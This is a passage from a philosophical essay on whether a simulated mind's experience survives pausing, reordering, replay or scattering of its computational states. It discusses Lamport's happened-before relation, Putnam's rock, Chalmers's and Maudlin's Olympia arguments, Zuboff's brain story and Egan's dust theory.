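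Some rules are reversible, meaning that every state has only one possible predecessor. With such a rule, the machine could start from the state for "ten" and compute "nine" from it, then "eight" from "nine", and so on. But then "five" would depend on "six". No numbering of these states passes Lewis's test for personal time. If we number them in the order of the count, each state depends on the one after it. If we number them in the order they were computed, the subject keeps losing memories.

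Egan describes a way the jump could be done. The machine could go through all the states in their normal order, but in a disguised encoding. It might store the numbers in an unusual format, or obscure how the data reflect the layout of the simulated space. At the end it would translate the last state into the standard encoding, and the Copy would have "jumped" ten seconds ahead. The machine could then produce the other states in any order Durham liked.

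This version undermines the Copy's argument. Egan notes that one could say it "obviously" makes no difference to the Copy how a machine represents its states. If so, the disguised computation contained a normal ten seconds of experience, with every state depending on the one before, and we don't need the scrambled states to explain anything. If the encoding does make a difference, something besides the pattern of the states matters, which the Copy denied. Either way, the trial doesn't support the claim that a mind doesn't need cause and effect.

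### Steps that can change places

A machine can't take a step until it has the results that the step needs. We can call the resulting order the dependency order: one step comes before another in it if the second needs the first's result, directly or through other steps. This order often leaves some freedom. Suppose that after "five" the subject goes through four steps, each of them really a bundle of much smaller ones:

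- *a*: it decides to say "six" and glance at the clock.
- *b*: it hears itself say "six".
- *c*: it sees the clock show 12:00:06.
- *d*: it notices that its voice and the clock agree.

Both *b* and *c* need *a*, and *d* needs both *b* and *c*. Of the 24 ways to order the four steps, the machine can use only *abcd* and *acbd*. Both work because hearing the voice and seeing the clock don't depend on each other. It can't use *adbc*, for example, because the subject would have to notice the agreement before it had heard the voice or seen the clock.

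Complete states must be computed in sequence, because each depends on the whole of the one before. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten counts respects this dependency, and only one order of Durham's 10,000 states does. Within a state, the order can vary. For example, a program that updates a million simulated neurons from their previous condition can update them in any order.

A machine can also run part of a simulation ahead of the rest. In the Game of Life, nothing in one corner of a large grid can affect the opposite corner for many generations, so a machine could compute the first corner several generations further than the second. So even an ordinary computation may produce a state with a later model time before one with an earlier model time.

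### "Happened before"

Engineers face the same issue when several computers work together. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered computers that communicate by sending messages, and defined a relation called "happened before" without using physical clocks. Write *x* → *y* if *x* happened before *y*. It is the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

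1. If *x* comes before *y* in the same process, then *x* → *y*.
2. If *x* is the sending of a message and *y* is its receipt, then *x* → *y*.
3. If *x* → *y* and *y* → *z*, then *x* → *z*.

Lamport calls two distinct events concurrent if neither happened before the other. Suppose the left machine computes *a*, *b* and *d*, in that order, and the right machine computes *c*. As soon as *a* is done, the left machine sends its result to the right one, which then computes *c* and sends that result back before *d* starts. Then *a* happened before everything else, *d* happened after everything else, and *b* and *c* are concurrent.

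Lamport's "happened before" relation is close to the dependency order, but it also orders some steps that don't depend on each other. If a single machine computes *b* and then *c*, Lamport's first condition makes *b* happen before *c*, even if *c* doesn't need *b*. This is because the relation is about which events could have affected which, and an earlier event in a process could always have affected a later one. To find out whether *c* actually uses the result of *b*, we have to look at the program.

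Lamport then gives each event a number, like a clock reading, and requires only that if *x* → *y* then *x* has the lower number. The steps *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* could have the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, or 1, 3, 2, 4, or 1, 2, 2, 3. Engineers sometimes need to put all the events in a single order, for example to decide which of two requests to grant first, so Lamport breaks ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. Different numberings can give different orders, and he stresses that the events determine only the partial order, which leaves concurrent events unranked.

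Lewis claimed that there is only one way to number the stages of a life, apart from the choice of zero. That seems too strong at the smallest scale for a subject spread over two machines. The numberings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4 are both consistent with the subject's memories and the causal links, but they put *b* and *c* in opposite orders.

### Where is the subject after some of the steps?

If the steps don't form a single line, we need another way to describe how far the subject has got. Computer scientists use consistent cuts. A cut divides the steps into those the machines have taken and those still to come. It is consistent if, for every step taken, the machines have also taken all the steps that happened before it. The two-machine example has six consistent cuts: no steps; *a* alone; *a* and *b*; *a* and *c*; *a*, *b* and *c*; and all four. A cut with only *a*, *b* and *d* isn't consistent,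 because the subject would have compared its voice with a clock it hadn't yet seen.

If the machines take the steps in the order *abcd*, the subject goes from *a* to the cut with *a* and *b*. If the order is *acbd*, it goes to the cut with *a* and *c*. Neither cut is earlier than the other, and in both orders the subject reaches the cut with *a*, *b* and *c* after the third step.

When two machines in one room compute *b* and *c*, a good enough clock might show that *b* finished a microsecond earlier. This difference in external time doesn't affect *d* or anything later, so nothing in the subject's life seems to put either one first in personal time. The subject's position in its own time would be a cut through a partial order, rather than a point on a single line as in Lewis's railway comparison.

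An operator who wants to pause a subject spread over several machines also needs a consistent cut. She can stop the machines at different external moments. But suppose she saves the right machine's state before it sends the result of *c*, and the left machine's state after it receives it. When she resumes the run, the right machine will send the result again, and the subject may see the clock twice.

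This looseness in the order of steps hardly matters for most self-locating beliefs. The thought "it is now six seconds past noon" takes many steps, and most of what goes into one thought affects the next, so the stages that hold such beliefs still come one after another, though the boundaries between them may be slightly unclear. The looseness would matter more if parts of a mind worked for a long time without affecting each other.

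### When no clock can settle the order

Lamport writes in his notes on the paper that his feel for special relativity let him see what the problem was. In relativity, too, one event definitely precedes another only if it could causally affect it. He explains that the order in relativity depends on messages that could have been sent, whereas his relation depends only on those that computers actually send. Light travels between two machines on a desk in a few nanoseconds, so if *b* finishes a microsecond before *c*, all observers agree that *b* finished first, even though the order makes no difference to the subject.

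Observers can disagree about the order of two steps if one runs on the Earth and the other on the Moon. Suppose the left machine, on Earth, finishes *a* at time zero and *b* one second later. The right machine, on the Moon, receives the result of *a* after 1.3 seconds and finishes *c* almost at once. In Earth time, *b* came 0.3 seconds before *c*. But someone traveling from the Earth toward the Moon at more than 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, of the speed of light would find that *c* came first, so there is no fact about which of the two came first, even in external time. The dependency order stays the same, since everyone agrees that *a* came first and that *d*, which has to wait for the Moon's reply, came last.

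If one half of a simulated brain were on Earth and the other on Mars, the delays would be much longer, because light takes about three minutes to travel between them even when Mars is at its closest. If each half waited for the other's results before every millisecond step, the subject would run at least 180,000 times slower than a brain, but its thoughts would come in the usual order. If the halves didn't wait, each would think for minutes before receiving anything from the other, and there might be no fact about which thought on Earth was simultaneous with which thought on Mars. It then seems more natural to count two subjects, each with its own centers, than one subject with a peculiar "now".

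### The order of experience

The order in which a subject experiences things can also differ from the order in which a machine processes them. Suppose a red lamp flashes in the simulated room, then a green one, but the machine processes the green flash first. If it records the model time of each flash, it can still produce a subject who sees red and then green. Similarly, when letters arrive out of order, we can check their dates to see who wrote first.

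The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuropsychologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that the time at which a human brain represents an event need not be the time at which the event seems to happen. One of their examples is color phi, an illusion that Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied. The experimenters lit two spots of different colors in different places, one after the other, each for 150 milliseconds with a 50-millisecond gap between them. People saw a single spot that moved across and abruptly changed color about halfway. If the first spot was red and the second green, the moving spot seemed to turn green before it reached the green spot's position, even though the brain had no information about the second color until the green spot lit up.

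The other example is the cutaneous rabbit, which Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick discovered. A device taps someone's arm, perhaps five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. People feel the taps hop up the arm in evenly spaced steps. If the device delivers only the five taps at the wrist, people feel all of them there. So the place where people feel the second tap depends on later taps.

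Psychologists call this kind of effect postdiction. It can extend over longer intervals, as in Herzog and colleagues' experiment with streams of shifting lines.

Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguish two explanations. In the "Orwellian" explanation, people briefly experience a stationary red spot, and the brain then replaces their memory of it with a false one. In the "Stalinesque" explanation, the brain delays the experience until the green spot has arrived, and makes up the motion in between before people are conscious of anything. Both explanations predict the same reports. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that at this scale there is no fact about which is right, because there is no single place or moment in the brain at which the results of its processing become conscious.

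The philosopher Ned Block objected, in a commentary published with the paper, that this begs the question against anyone who thinks there is more to an experience than its effects on what people judge and report. If they are right, people either briefly experienced a stationary red spot or they didn't, even if nobody can tell which. Block seems right about the logic of the argument, although his objection doesn't give us a way to find out.

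All of these illusions preserve the dependency order. The brain receives the green flash before it produces either an experience or a memory of a spot turning green, so each step still uses only the results of earlier ones. The experiments show that the brain can revise the apparent order and timing of events over a few hundred milliseconds. They don't make it more likely that Durham's Copy could experience an orderly count if its states didn't depend on one another.

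An accurate simulation of a person watching the two spots would raise the same puzzle, but researchers could inspect every state. They could check whether the program represented a stationary red spot before the green flash, and whether it later overwrote that representation. They would still have to decide whether the subject was conscious of the stationary spot before then, and Dennett and Kinsbourne would disagree with Block about whether that question had an answer.

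## What makes physical events the steps of one computation?

So far we have assumed that the machine carries out the counting subject's computation, and asked only when and in what order it takes the steps. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that it carries out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't cover this relation. We need an account of implementation to know which physical events in the machine, such as movements of electric charge, are the subject's steps, and therefore when the subject says "six".

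### Putnam's rock

On the simple mapping account, a physical system implements a computation as long as its physical states can be matched to the computation's states so that they follow one another as the matching abstract states do. Schweizer, who traces this account to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, recommends it for its minimalism and elegance. On this account, a blinking lamp implements a machine that alternates between two states, whatever the lamp is made of.

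Unfortunately, it also counts nearly everything else as a computation. The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss wondered whether the molecules in a pail of water standing in the sun might by chance briefly run a human being's program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that chance isn't needed, because every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, and a finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

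Chalmers (1996) details the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between states A and B.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep affecting it.
2. Let *s*₁ be the range of conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the range for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. No condition recurs, so these ranges don't overlap.
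3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever its condition falls in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it falls in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Match *a* to A and *b* to B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, which matches ABABABA.

State *a* is contrived, but Chalmers doesn't base his case on that, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could exclude such states. Our use of a clock to pick out the ranges isn't a good objection either, because whether the rock is in *a* depends only on its physical condition.

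The same recipe works for the counting subject. We divide the seven minutes into as many intervals as the subject has states and match each interval to a state, in order. The intervals can differ in length, so we can put "six" at 12:01 or at 12:06, with or without a long pause before it. If the simple mapping account were correct, and implementing the right computation were enough for a mind, the rock would run the subject on countless schedules at once, with a "six" at almost any external time we chose.

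### What the rock would have done

Chalmers accepts that the rock goes from *a* to *b*, but objects that a real implementation would do so reliably, meaning that if the system were in state *a*, however it got there, it would go to *b*. If someone had knocked the rock off its ledge at 12:03, it might have entered a condition that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam tried to show that being in *a* determines the move to *b*, but his proof uses information about outside influences during the next minute, which amounts to assuming much of what he has to prove.

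Implementation also requires the right transitions from states the system never enters on a given run. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and its rule takes C to D and D back to C. On this run it only alternates between A and B, but it would have gone to D if it had been in C. Putnam's recipe doesn't specify which conditions of the rock would count as C, let alone ensure that they would lead to D. It matches only a trace, the sequence of states on one particular run.

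Chalmers then shows that a rock can meet both requirements if it has two particular parts. One works like a clock, going reliably through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The other works like a dial, staying in whatever position someone puts it. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a scratch as the dial. With the dial at position 1, we match successive clock states to A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at position 2, we match them to C, D, C, D. So if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to D.

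Chalmers concludes that an automaton without inputs has too little structure to describe a mind, because each state fixes the rest of its history. With inputs, the same state can lead to different histories. A clock can't imitate this because its next state is the same whatever the input. But a system that records all its inputs can, because every possible history leaves it in a different physical state, which we can match to the correct abstract one. Strangely, this means that a machine that always outputs zero, if given a dial and a record of its inputs, also implements a machine that works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero anyway.

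### States with parts

To exclude such cases, Chalmers uses what he calls combinatorial state automata. Each state is a list of values, one for each part of the state, and a rule determines each part's new value from the old values. In an implementation, each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rule specifies.

For example, suppose two switches, *x* and *y*, are each either 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, while *y* becomes 1 if exactly one switch was 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from (1, 0), the switches go to (0, 1), then (1, 1), then back to (1, 0).

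Suppose the top half of the rock stands for *x* and the bottom half for *y*, and we label their conditions in the first three minutes to match. The top half's first-minute condition and the bottom half's second-minute condition then both count as 1. If the two halves had been in those conditions at the same time, *x* should have stayed at 1 under the rule. But the top half of a rock hardly responds to the bottom half, so it would have gone on to its own second-minute condition, which counts as 0. The labels fit what happened, but the halves don't interact in the way the switches do.

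Putnam's construction still works in principle if every part of a system records the whole previous state. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers calculates that a system imitating a brain in this way would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second. He still thinks his definition should exclude such a system, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he does not work out the details.

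### Other ways to exclude the rock

Few philosophers now defend the simple mapping account without adding something to it, but philosophers disagree about what to add. Mechanistic accounts add that a computing system must be a mechanism whose function is to process its internal states according to a rule. A rock has no such function. The rule must also be medium-independent, meaning that it concerns differences between states and not what the states are made of. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Computation and the Mind*, treat this requirement as part of the notion of physical computation.

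They also have a "robust" mapping account, which requires that someone could use the system. According to the commentary *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, a mechanism too large for any conceivable agent to manage would fail this condition. That would exclude the system that outgrows the universe. The condition is less convincing as a requirement for having a mind, because it isn't clear why a subject's experience should depend on whether anyone could operate its machine. Kersten and a co-author criticize several recent conditions on implementation for mixing intuitions about computation with intuitions about consciousness. But they think the mechanistic account can explain many of these intuitions and still allow conscious computers.

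Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, defends a semantic view, which appeals to what a system's states represent. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats implementation as a primitive notion, which we can explain by its connections to other notions but can't define in simpler terms. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if every system implements every computation, the claim that a system implements a particular one can still be substantial, relative to a way of regarding the system that context makes salient. This may well be enough for engineers, but it is harder to accept for a mind, since whether the subject is counting at 12:06 shouldn't depend on how others regard its machine.

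Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues instead that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. Structure that plays no part in those changes isn't required.

### Which irregularities does each account allow?

The definitions barely mention schedules, and none sets a minimum speed. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) imagines a machine that performs one cycle every 1,000 years and spends 999 of those years in pieces scattered far apart. It has the same computational description as a fast machine. Maudlin finds it exceedingly odd that such a machine might be conscious, but sees no way to turn the oddness into an objection.

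A pause is slightly harder for Chalmers's account to handle because he requires reliable transitions. If the operator may or may not reload the file, the state for "five" doesn't reliably lead to "six". We can avoid this problem by treating the restart as part of the machine's normal conditions. On mechanistic accounts, speed could matter to some functions. A computer that steadies an aircraft fails if its correct answers come an hour late.

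Steps can be reordered only if they don't need each other's results, except on the simple mapping account. That account also requires complete states to follow in sequence, but if they don't, we can relabel the same physical events so that they do.

Moving the subject to another machine raises the question of what counts as one part. Chalmers worries that his requirement of separate regions is too strict, because many computers use virtual memory, in which a value may be stored in different places at different times, with a pointer to its current location. He suggests a more flexible notion of independence, or a definition in two stages. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* proposes information-based criteria for independence. With a change of this kind, the file that holds "five" can move from one computer to another without ending the computation.

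| Account | Pause | Change of speed | Change of order | Change of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes | Yes | Yes, by relabeling the events | Yes |
| Structured states (Chalmers) | Yes, if the restart is reliable | Yes | Only for independent steps | Yes, if a part can change its location |
| Mechanistic | Yes | Yes, unless the function has a deadline | Only for independent steps | Yes, if the machines form one mechanism |
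| Dispositional (Klein) | Yes, with no computing in the gap | Yes | Only for independent steps | Yes, if the new material has the right dispositions |

### Playing back a record

The accounts differ more clearly over replay, which produces states from a stored record instead of computing each from the one before. Suppose the machine computes the count on Monday and stores every state, then on Tuesday loads the states one by one at the original speed. Does the subject count again on Tuesday?

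On the simple mapping account, a machine that loads saved states in their original order still runs the computation, because the same states occur in the same order. For Chalmers it doesn't, because the loaded states don't depend on the ones before them. If we had altered Tuesday's "five" so that the subject had a sudden cramp, the machine would still have loaded Monday's "six", in which the subject feels no cramp. He remarks that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does but wouldn't be a cognitive system. On a mechanistic account, too, the machine can fail to run the computation, because it is copying files and not applying the subject's rule to them.

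A machine also loads a stored state when it resumes a paused run, but it does so only once and then computes "six" from that state. If someone changes the stored state during the pause, "six" changes too.

Replay also makes the reordered schedule easy to produce. Once there is a record, the machine can load "six" to "ten" before "one" to "five", or go through Durham's 10,000 states in any order. If replay is enough for experience, there are two centers for "six", one on Monday and one on Tuesday, and a subject who wonders what day it is has to consider both. If it isn't, the only "six" happened on Monday, and Tuesday's scrambled states are no evidence of what a scrambled life would be like.

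Hashlife uses stored results but is not a replay in this sense, because a different current pattern would lead to a different stored result. A replay program uses only the position in the sequence, so it loads state 6,000 after state 5,999, whatever state 5,999 contains.

A programmer could combine replay with computation. Before loading each stored state, the program compares the current state with the record. If they match, it loads the next one. If they don't, it stops the replay and computes the rest of the run. This program has all the transitions that Chalmers requires, including the one from a "five" with a cramp. But if nobody interferes, it differs from a replay only in making the comparisons, and the code for computing the states never runs. Could that unused code determine whether anyone is counting?

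### Olympia

Maudlin's paper raises this problem with a machine made of water troughs. (Bruno Marchal had found a similar argument independently in 1988, according to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a summary on a mailing list.) Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

- *Sufficiency*: for any type of conscious experience, there is a program and an input such that every machine that runs the program on that input has the experience.
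- *Necessity*: a system can have the experience only if it performs some nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience*: what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so an inert object that doesn't interact with it makes no difference.

Maudlin begins with Klara, a clockwork computer that reads and writes on a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Suppose Klara has a toothache when she runs a certain program on a certain arrangement of water. Maudlin replaces her in four stages.

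1. He rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right, and gives her a map so that her computation is unaffected. If she has to return to a trough, he puts a second one further along the row and connects the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
2. He removes Klara and sends a simple arm along the row. The arm strikes a rod to drain one trough, leaves the next alone and fills another from a hose, just as Klara would have done. But it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin says it isn't processing any information, and on its own it can't have a toothache if *necessity* is true.
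3. He attaches a float to each trough and connects it by a chain to a copy of Klara. Each copy is frozen, with a block of wood in its gears, in the state that Klara would have reached at that trough. As the arm passes, it briefly unlatches the float. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is. If it isn't, the float moves and pulls out the block, and that copy takes over while the arm shuts down.
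4. He calls the whole assembly Olympia, and defines her state by the position of the arm or, if one of the copies is running, by the state of that copy.

Whatever the troughs contain, Olympia now goes through the same states as Klara and makes the same changes to the water. She therefore runs the program, and by *sufficiency* she has a toothache when she runs it on the original arrangement. But on that run no float moves and every copy of Klara stays frozen. Removing the copies wouldn't change the activity, so by *supervenience* the arm would still have a toothache without them, which contradicts *necessity*.

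Maudlin says he finds it no easier to understand how neurons could produce a toothache than how a row of troughs could, so his argument doesn't rely on the troughs seeming odd. He also forbids contrived states, such as a rock's "sitting on the table from 12:00 to 12:01". In a later paper, Klein notes that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on Putnam's, since Maudlin assumes that requirements about what would have happened under other conditions are enough to exclude the rock. Maudlin tries to show that those same requirements can't explain consciousness.

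### Which claim should go?

One response is that removing the copies of Klara does change Olympia's activity, because it changes what would have happened if the water had been different. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though a harder push would now send it somewhere else.

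He makes the same point about Olympia with much smaller changes. Suppose someone hangs a second block between the gears of each copy, without letting it touch anything. The copies could no longer start, so Olympia would no longer be running the program. Or suppose the chains slowly rust over many runs, until one day they would snap if a float pulled them. On the view Maudlin attacks, the toothache stops that day although nothing moves differently, which seems very hard to believe.

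A computationalist could still give up *supervenience*. Chalmers says in a footnote that the disputed conditionals are part of what computational organization is, and that the argument needs a fuller treatment. Mallah also defends requiring these conditionals. But Maudlin thinks giving up *supervenience* would be hard to accept, because a similar case could arise in a brain. If the same neurons fired in the same pattern on two occasions, researchers would infer the same experience. A computationalist who rejects *supervenience* would have to allow that the person might be unconscious the second time because someone had cut a connection between neurons that weren't firing.

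Dropping the requirement brings back Putnam's problem. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues only that every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program over a limited time. If consciousness depended only on the trace, this claim would imply that rocks have minds.

Several replies try to avoid both results by examining what the machine does on the actual run. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia isn't computing, because in a real computation the input is an active cause of what the machine does. Klara fills a trough because of what she has read, whereas the arm would have filled it anyway. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, similarly argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations.

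Klein's dispositional account leaves out the idle copies. If implementation requires only structure that plays a part in the activity, a system can implement a program running on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others. Rusty chains and extra blocks then make no difference to whether the system implements the program. The account doesn't imply that the arm has a toothache, because it leaves open whether the arm's movements are the right kind of activity.

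I'm inclined to require that each part's new state be caused by the old states of the parts that the rule mentions.

The rock fails this test because its halves don't influence each other in the required pattern. The arm fails because its movements don't come from the water levels, and plain replay fails because Tuesday's "six" comes from Monday's file, not from Tuesday's "five". Maudlin says we must consider active causal connections as well as what would have happened. The test agrees with the causal condition in Lewis's account of personal time, but it has borderline cases. In the program that checks before it loads, Tuesday's "five" helps cause "six", since the machine wouldn't have loaded the file without a match, but everything in "six", including the memory of having just said "five", comes from Monday's file.

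The test also has an odd consequence for partly replayed runs. Suppose on Tuesday the machine computes "one" to "five", loads Monday's "six" without checking anything, and computes "seven" to "ten" from there. The states are the same as in an ordinary run, and the subject notices nothing. But by this test, Tuesday's "five" has no successor, and Tuesday's "seven" continues Monday's "six" after what amounts to a day's pause.

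## Could a mind exist in scattered events that nothing connects?

On the scattered schedule, the ten states of the count arise on unconnected machines at arbitrary times. According to the dust theory, the hypothesis behind Egan's *Permutation City*, the subject would still experience an ordinary count. On this theory, specks of dust could even replace the machines, as long as some way of interpreting them yielded the right states.

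### From a pause to the dust

The theory sounds less strange when it comes at the end of a series of small steps:

1. *Pauses.* If a machine stops between two of a subject's states and continues later, the subject has the same experience as if the machine hadn't stopped.
2. *Speed and place.* The experience is also the same if the machine runs at a different speed, or if another machine takes over from a saved state.
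3. *Order.* It is the same if the states arise in a different order in external time.
4. *Causes.* It is the same if none of the states causes any other, as long as they all occur.
5. *Encoding.* The physical form of the states doesn't matter, so any event counts as a given state if some rule matches the two.
6. *Supply.* The universe contains enough events to match every state of every possible mind.

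It follows that every possible mind exists, scattered through the universe, and that no arrangement of events makes any difference to it.

Causal connection drops out at *Causes*. None of the earlier steps requires us to give it up, not even *Order*, because a time traveler's stages can occur out of order and still depend on one another. (*Encoding* and *Supply* together resemble Putnam's claim about rocks, and face the same objections.)

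*Causes* looks similar to the premises before it because the same reason seems to support all of the first four, that the subject couldn't notice the difference. But a subject with no experience wouldn't notice anything either, as with Durham's Copy. When an operator pauses a run, we have a separate reason to believe in the subject's experience, since the machine does everything it would have done in an ordinary run. The scattered schedule gives us no such reason.

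There is a better argument for *Causes*. Suppose lightning destroys someone halfway through a sentence and, by coincidence, particles elsewhere form an exact duplicate who finishes it. We may be inclined to say that the duplicate is conscious, and perhaps that one stream of experience runs across the break. If one such break doesn't rule this out, why would two, or a break between every state and the next?

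A brain with a single break still works before and after it, and within each stretch, each state depends on earlier ones. But if there is a break after every step, no unbroken stretch is long enough to contain even a short thought. The number of breaks could matter even if there is no exact number at which experience stops.

### The brain in many baths

Zuboff's 1981 philosophical fiction *The Story of a Brain* drops the usual conditions of experience in much the same way. A young man's body is rotting, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to give it pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres.

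The friends think of joining the halves with wires, and then by radio. But the signals would take slightly too long to cross the gap, while the neurons in each half kept their normal pace, so the pattern of firing would be wrong. They decide instead to fit each half with a device that plays the impulses the other half would have sent, so neither half now affects the other. A worrier named Cassander asks whether causal connection might be essential to the experience. His colleagues reply by asking how either half could know where its impulses come from. They accept this reply and then see no reason to run both halves on the same day.

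The friends gave up causal connection only because the wires were too slow. Living neurons can't easily wait for a late signal, though the halves of a simulated brain could wait for each other, like the ones on Earth and Mars. The delay was a practical problem, and it gave the friends no reason to think that causal connection was unnecessary.

Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath, and billions of people each look after one. They still fire the neurons in the right order, although their predecessors had stopped caring about when the two halves ran. Then a man named Spoilar reasons that neurons of the same type are interchangeable, so one could fire for all of them. He adds that a neuron's earlier firings make no difference to it. A single firing of one neuron of each type should therefore be enough for every possible experience, and this already happens in any living head.

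Putnam needed contrived labels to find a computation in a rock, while Zuboff gets a similar result with real neurons that fire. So a rule against contrived states wouldn't exclude Spoilar's conclusion, but a rule requiring the firings to affect one another would.

### The superfluous clock

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a conclusion that Egan considers essentially the same as the dust theory. He first published it in the magazine *Telepolis*, in the essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1996). In a later version, Moravec (1998) argues that a process encodes a simulated world if there is some way of decoding that world from it. Some decodings require too much computation for us, but better computers might make them practical, so he proposes accepting every mathematically possible one.

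This criterion is far too loose, because a large enough lookup table can turn any process into any sequence of scenes. By this criterion, a ticking clock simulates a world if we have a book with a page about that world for each tick. The clock is then unnecessary, since a reader can turn the pages at any pace. Moravec concludes that simulated minds exist in the way Plato thought numbers do, and that computers, books and brains are ways of looking at them.

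In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) argues that a mind can exist without anyone outside to interpret it. He imagines an experimenter who builds a conscious program in a virtual world, along with a box that translates the program's states into conversation. The experimenter dies on the way home, and the box is destroyed with him. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects that it contains a mind. Moravec thinks the mind still exists because it observes itself. But if self-observation is enough for an interpretation to exist, he sees no way to exclude any interpretation that contains a self-aware observer.

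The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Destroying the box doesn't change how the computer gets from one state to the next, so it is reasonable to think that the mind survives. In the case of the clock, everything about the simulated world is in the book, so burning the book would leave only a ticking clock.

### Fred, Sam and the demon

Lewis uses a story about a demon to show why a life needs more than matching stages. The demon creates Fred from nothing, as if in the middle of a life, choosing his characteristics at random. Fred lives for a while and dies. Much later, an unrelated man named Sam comes to resemble Fred as he was when the demon made him. When the resemblance is perfect, the demon destroys Sam.

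Lewis denies that Sam and Fred are one person, because Fred's first stages don't depend on Sam's last ones. He denies this even though Sam's stages followed by Fred's seem to form the life of a time traveler, who is born as Sam, vanishes, and reappears earlier as Fred with all his memories. This apparent traveler changes as gradually as an ordinary person does.

In another version, the demon remembers Fred, steers Sam toward the same condition, and destroys Sam at the right moment. The match then has a causal explanation, but Lewis says it is the wrong sort. Sam's last stages depend on what Fred was like, whereas a time traveler's first stages after the jump would depend on his last stages before it.

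Almost every step in the scattered count is a join of this kind. If "five" and "six" arise by chance on unconnected machines, they are related in the same way as Sam and Fred in the first version, so by Lewis's definition they don't belong to one subject.

A defender of the dust theory can accept this and still keep much of the theory. Lewis's case is about who counts as one person, and nothing in it suggests that Fred is unconscious. When Fred appears, he presumably feels like someone who has just traveled in time. Perhaps each scattered state, too, is a brief subject that seems to remember the earlier counts. But Fred's experience is easy to grant because he has a working brain and goes on living for some time. *Causes* assumes an answer to the harder question of whether a lone state has any experience.

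### Is causation anything more than correlation?

Some readers suggested to Egan that a sequence of states can be conscious only if real causal relations connect them. He replied that the whole point of the dust theory is that causality is nothing more than the correlations between states.

Many philosophers accept part of this reply. Following David Hume, they think that causation consists of regular patterns and that no further force ties a cause to its effect. Lewis, too, held that what causes what depends on how local facts are distributed over space and time, but he still counted Fred and Sam as two people. In these theories, the patterns depend on which events occur near which others and in what order, and according to the dust theory that arrangement is irrelevant.

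It is also doubtful that the scattered states are correlated. Suppose we find a thousand places where the dust forms a "five" and a thousand where it forms something else, and look at what comes next in each. On a working machine, "six" comes after nearly every "five" and after hardly anything else. In the dust, "six" is equally rare after both, so finding a "five" doesn't help us predict what comes next. We could search the whole universe for a "six" to pair with our "five", but we can get a perfect pattern out of anything if we may choose the cases. For example, if we picked only the heads followed by tails from a million coin tosses, heads would seem to predict tails.

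To avoid this, Egan has to deny that the dust has any arrangement of its own. Chalmers seems to understand the theory this way. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), an interview about his book, he describes the dust as entities with no spatial or temporal properties. Our own space, time and laws would then also be patterns in the dust. The correlations that physicists measure would have no better standing than those that hold the scattered subject together, so we couldn't object that its states were far apart.

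I don't see a contradiction in this. But the argument for the dust theory began with pauses, which are gaps in external time, and if external time is just one more pattern, the argument has removed its own starting point.

Chalmers objects that the theory makes it too easy for things to be real, because it omits his requirement about what would have happened if a state had been different. He says he and Egan discussed this by email, and that Egan argued for his own theory of causation.

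The dust could satisfy Chalmers's condition only if a law determined which state succeeds which, and the pure theory has no such law. The condition requires, for example, that if "five" had included a sudden cramp, "six" would have included a memory of it. Because the dust contains every state, it contains a "five" in which the subject has a cramp and a "six" in which it remembers one. But it also contains a "six" with no such memory, and nothing in the dust makes one "six" rather than the other the successor of the "five" with the cramp.

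### Why is our world so orderly?

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, although he says he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. His own objection is empirical. If every arrangement of the dust that contained lasting observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those surrounded by uniform physical laws by billions to one. We observe simple laws that seem to hold everywhere, which is strong evidence against the theory.

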